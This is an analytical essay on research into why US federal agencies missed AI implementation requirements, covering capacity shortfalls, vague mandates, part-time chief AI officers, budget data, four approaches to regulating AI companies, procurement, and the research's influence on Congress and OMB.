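Lawrence, Cui and Ho gave two main reasons for the failures. Agencies lacked the people, money and leadership to do the work, and the instructions were often too vague for officials to know what they had to do. The evidence that the instructions were vague is strong, since even the researchers could not establish which agencies had to publish a plan. Their evidence that agencies lacked capacity was mostly indirect. Later research strengthened it, but also found that agencies with part-time AI officers and little AI money could still publish what the White House asked for.

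### Weak capacity and vague instructions

Lawrence and colleagues drew on earlier research into why governments fail to carry out their own policies. In one analysis of 22,000 regulations that OMB had reviewed, vacant leadership posts, short staffing and heavy workloads made it harder for presidents to advance their priorities. Agencies working on AI also compete with industry for specialists. By one estimate, 60 percent of new machine learning PhDs went into industry in 2020 and less than 2 percent into government.

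Vague instructions add to agencies' work because each agency must first decide whether a rule applies to it and to which of its software. Lawrence and colleagues criticized the drafters for not trying to settle what counts as a federal "agency", which left the question to officials lower down, though they did not think there was one correct definition. They also cited research on front-line officials, which found that policies failed more often because staff lacked the means to carry them out than because staff opposed them.

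### Other explanations

The researchers did not rule out other causes, such as officials putting less effort into orders they expect to be short-lived. Agencies may have seen the Trustworthy AI Order, which Trump signed after his election defeat, as less urgent or even less legitimate. This would fit the order's confirmed implementation rate, which was lower than that of the AI Leadership Order he signed in the middle of his term. But this explanation does not account for the failures under the AI in Government Act, which no president could revoke.

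Another possibility is that agencies comply when it helps them. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, for example, may have listed so many uses of AI to show the public why that work deserved more money, and it did later receive more. An agency for which AI is a side issue has less to gain from a long list.

Some of the theories that Lawrence and colleagues cited also concern motivation more than ability. Agencies have many tasks and answer to several superiors, so they may neglect duties that nobody enforces or that seem far from their main work. The researchers treated these theories as compatible with weak capacity, but neglect calls for pressure from above rather than the staff and money an agency needs when it cannot do the work. Customs and Border Protection, for example, had already described its facial recognition system in public, so a lack of staff probably does not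 explain why the system was missing from the inventory.

The study could not separate these causes because it relied on public documents, not interviews with agencies. Larger agencies published more inventories, which fits the capacity explanation. But OMB also has more authority over many of the largest agencies, so its supervision could explain the difference.

Lawrence and colleagues answered some of these objections. They acknowledged that agencies might be doing work out of public view, but said that so many missed deadlines were serious in a field moving this fast, and that the difficulty of finding the documents was itself a sign of poor implementation. On whether agencies might miss deadlines just as often in other fields, they wrote, "Perhaps that is so". They knew of few comparable studies outside AI, and thought the problem mattered in AI regardless.

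The last reply is a reasonable defense of the topic, but it doesn't help identify the cause. If agencies neglect every kind of reporting duty, hiring AI experts will not fix the problem. The researchers' wording on the cause varied. They concluded that the findings "strongly suggest" a shortage of resources, leadership and capacity, but they requested money only if a lack of capacity was to blame.

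### The recommendations

The 2022 report had declined to make detailed recommendations. In the 2023 paper, Lawrence and colleagues made three.

Lawrence and her co-authors first recommended clearer mandates. An order should name the agencies and sub-agencies that must comply, define the AI it covers, and specify how to interpret an agency's silence. This would take little effort, and it follows directly from the study's best evidence. If every agency without AI had to publish a statement saying so, a missing inventory would clearly be a failure to comply.

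They also asked Congress to pay for technical expertise, because agencies may treat new duties without new money as "unfunded mandates" and do the minimum. They called for senior leadership at the White House and the agencies. As evidence, they noted that nearly all the agencies that published inventories after the 2022 report were CFO Act agencies, over which OMB has more authority.

Lawrence and colleagues worried that agencies would treat the requirements as boxes to tick. An Agency AI Plan is meant to make an agency think about which of its powers apply to AI and what it should do with them, but an agency can publish a plan without doing that thinking. Lawrence and colleagues warned that if the tracked measures became goals in themselves, they would no longer reliably show whether agencies were prepared. Their own count has the same problem, since an agency could improve its score by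 posting an empty document.

### Chief AI officers and their budgets

From 2024, OMB required agencies to have chief AI officers to coordinate AI use, promote innovation and manage the risks. At CFO Act agencies, the officer had to be a senior executive. Wang and colleagues looked for these officers at the 266 agencies they had checked for Compliance Plans, and interviewed some of the officers anonymously. Lawrence commented on the study but was not an author.

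By October 2024, 80 agencies had publicly named an officer, including 33 of the 35 largest. Of the 80 officers, 71 (89 percent) also held another post, most often chief information officer. Only the Department of Justice had appointed someone from outside government, a professor of computer science. Just over half the officers had identifiable technology experience outside government, but few had worked specifically on AI. One officer told the researchers that even the council where the officers meet had too little knowledge of AI.

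Filling the AI post with an official who already has another job can be reasonable. Some officers said that a small agency might not have enough AI work for a full-time post, and that insiders already knew the agency's systems. Officers at larger agencies saw more need for a dedicated position because they also had to answer questions from Congress, auditors and the press.

In their 2025 budget requests, 65 percent of the 266 agencies did not specifically ask for AI funds. Another 34 agencies mentioned AI without giving it a separate amount, so only 60, or 23 percent, had a separate line for it. The Department of Defense asked for $435 million for its chief digital and AI officer, while other agencies asked for an average of $270,000 to run the equivalent office. Outside Defense, the agencies that requested staff for their AI officers asked for between one and nine full-time positions each.

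The figures do not show that most agencies spent nothing on AI, because agencies may have paid for it from general technology budgets, and a department's request may have covered its sub-agencies. But the agencies' Compliance Plans support the explanation that they lacked capacity. Of the 42 agencies that published plans, 28 reported barriers to using AI responsibly, commonly a lack of money, skilled staff or computing infrastructure. The Commerce Department called AI governance "broadly unfunded".

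This is better evidence of weak capacity than Lawrence, Cui and Ho had in 2022. It also complicates their explanation, because most large agencies had met the Compliance Plan requirement despite having mostly part-time officers and little dedicated money. Clearer instructions and White House attention may therefore be enough to get a document published, but doing the work it describes takes staff and money. The officers' interviews support this distinction. Wang and colleagues concluded from them that short deadlines and a narrow focus on risk rules could encourage "compliance theater", in which agencies formally follow the rules without providing much leadership on AI.

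### Staffing in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration kept the chief AI officer role in its April 2025 memorandum and told OMB's director to set up a council of the officers within 90 days, according to GovCIO Media's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*. The council will end after five years unless the director extends it. The federal chief AI officer chairs it, according to the Chief AI Officers Council's *Leadership & Members* page.

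That post is also part-time. Greg Barbaccia held it while serving as federal chief information officer, and was due to leave at the end of August 2026, according to DiMolfetta's *Greg Barbaccia to leave federal CIO role at end of August* (2026). Agencies have had turnover too. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* covers 27 former officers and found that the job mostly reinforced their existing careers.

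There is less evidence on whether agency officers still hold two jobs. GovCIO Media's *Why Federal Tech Leaders Are Wearing Many Hats* reports that 30 percent of the chief data officers who answered a survey by the Data Foundation and Deloitte had also served as chief AI officer in 2025. Only 12 percent of the 189 people who were sent the survey responded, so the 30 percent is about seven people at most.

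Meanwhile, the wider federal workforce shrank. In 2025, agencies encouraged resignations, laid people off, dismissed probationary staff and restricted hiring, according to GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026). Probationary staff are mostly recent hires, so the dismissals may have included people who joined during the Biden administration's drive to recruit AI specialists. However, GAO's review covered the workforce in general and does not establish how many AI specialists left.

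In October 2026, an IT official at the Department of Agriculture said the cuts made it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop, meaning a person who checks or approves what an AI system does (Will, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, 2026). This is one official's view of one department, but if it is accurate, the department was losing the staff to supervise AI while still trying to expand its knowledge of the technology. Denford, Dawson and Desouza warned in *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (2026) that the administration's emphasis on rapid adoption may produce uneven results across agencies.

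### Four ways to regulate AI

Lawrence also applied the question of capacity to the regulation of private companies. She and Neel Guha, a law and computer science student at Stanford, were the lead authors of *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), a law review article written with nine others, including Ho. The title refers to the technical problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues argued that regulation can go wrong in a similar way. A rule may fail to reduce the harm that prompted it, or may advance one value at the expense of another. For instance, a regulator may want companies to collect little personal data and also to test their systems for racial bias, but the test requires data on race.

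The article examines whether the technology exists to comply with each of four common proposals and whether the government could enforce them.

**Disclosure** requires companies to give the public information about their AI. It is the easiest to set up because companies do most of the work and lawmakers need only agree that the public should know something. But some rules require information that nobody can reliably produce, such as a full explanation of why a complex model gave a particular answer. Regulators also need a way to check what companies report. Guha and Lawrence's team cited the federal inventories as a warning, because a list that omits a major facial recognition system may falsely reassure the public. They also noted that small agencies had struggled with the inventories more than large ones, and expected small companies to struggle too.

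**Registration** requires companies to give information to the government, sometimes with a ban on unregistered models. Deciding which models to include is difficult. Proposed tests include the computing power used in training and a score of at least 1300 on the SAT, the US college admissions exam. Neither reliably measures danger, and a model can gain abilities after registration through further training or new software tools. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023), a shorter version of the argument, adds that a company could evade a limit on computing power by building several smaller models and combining their outputs.

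**Licensing** requires companies to get government approval before they develop or release a system. It demands the most from the government, which would need clear standards, pre-release tests and probably a dedicated agency. The authors thought setting these up would take months or years. They also feared that only rich companies could afford to comply, which would reduce competition and shut out independent safety researchers. They noted that some companies supporting licenses stood to benefit from them.

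**Auditing** means verifying that a system meets a rule or standard. No federal agency was well placed to do this, and private auditors may go easy on the companies that pay them. The standards are also unsettled. New York City's law on AI hiring tools relies on a rule of thumb that compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. Such an audit does not consider whether the employer has a good business reason for a difference or whether a less discriminatory tool exists.

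Guha and colleagues recommended that companies report harmful incidents to the government, as makers of medical devices already do. They also proposed a public body to oversee private AI auditors, modeled on the board that supervises the auditors of public companies. They opposed creating a single new AI regulator. At least eight agencies already had powers over AI, and a new one would compete with them for the same few experts. They also warned lawmakers against passing broad principles such as fairness and expecting engineers to work out what those principles mean.

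Incident reporting would cost less than licensing, but it reveals most harms only after they have happened, so it offers limited protection against a first catastrophe. For biological weapons, the article argued that closer checks on laboratories might do more than restrictions on AI models, and supported this by showing that Wikipedia offered pointers similar to those students had obtained from chatbots in 2023. Models have improved greatly since then, so the comparison is out of date, but the case for checking laboratories does not depend on it.

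The shorter version also cited the 2023 paper as evidence that the inventories had "strained federal agencies", but that paper did not measure how much work the inventories took.

### How the government buys AI

Private companies supply around half of the government's AI, according to an estimate by Senator Gary Peters that Lawrence cited on the Stanford Legal podcast in April 2024. How well an agency can follow rules on AI therefore depends partly on its ability to choose and check suppliers' products.

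Lawrence acknowledged that inflexible laws, the budget cycle and old computer systems cause difficulties, but put much of the blame on how agencies treat procurement. Officials avoid risks and sometimes believe that the law forbids things it allows. They could talk to companies earlier to learn what AI can do, and use quality assurance surveillance plans, which set out how the buyer will check a contractor's work. Working in procurement has also not been a route to an agency's top jobs. Lawrence wanted procurement staff to take part in discussions with chief AI officers, and was "a little bit optimistic" because AI had drawn so much attention to procurement.

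Ho offered some support for her optimism. He had expected about 32 people at an online class on AI for procurement officials, but 2,300 federal employees attended. He also stressed that without technical experts, an agency may be unable to tell a useful product from "AI snake oil". Lawrence agreed, so her emphasis on culture adds to the case for hiring experts.

### Influence on Congress and the agencies

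The clearest evidence of the 2022 report's influence is in Congress, where Ho presented its findings to a Senate committee in May 2023 in *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2023). He told senators about the missing Agency AI Plans and OPM's overdue forecast of AI jobs, then asked Congress to empower chief AI officers, create new ways for technical experts to join government, improve procurement, and invest in computing and data.

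That December, Ho cited both versions of the study and the regulation article in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2023), his testimony to a House subcommittee. He used the study to argue that Biden's new AI order would need money and expertise. He also recommended incident reporting and opposed licenses for developing general-purpose AI models. The work thus reached lawmakers, but through one of its own authors.

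Lawrence recalled on the podcast that Congress held a hearing about the work, others cited it, and officials from executive agencies thanked the team and asked to see the underlying research. She did not name the agencies or say what they did with the research.

Several later rules resemble the study's recommendations. OMB's 2024 memorandum required senior officials to lead on AI. It also required agencies without covered AI to publish a statement saying so, which distinguished them from agencies that had failed to report. OMB also told agencies to post their inventories at a standard web address. The match is incomplete because OMB again left it unclear whether sub-agencies needed their own plans, and many agencies still lacked dedicated funds.

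The resemblance does not prove that the study caused the changes. Lawrence, Cui and Ho had asked for senior leadership in general, while the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the White House, specifically proposed chief AI officers. Ho was a member of that committee, so the study may have influenced the proposal through him, but others were also calling for the role. The study is unlikely to have caused the statutory duty to publish inventories, because Congress passed it in the month the 2022 report appeared.
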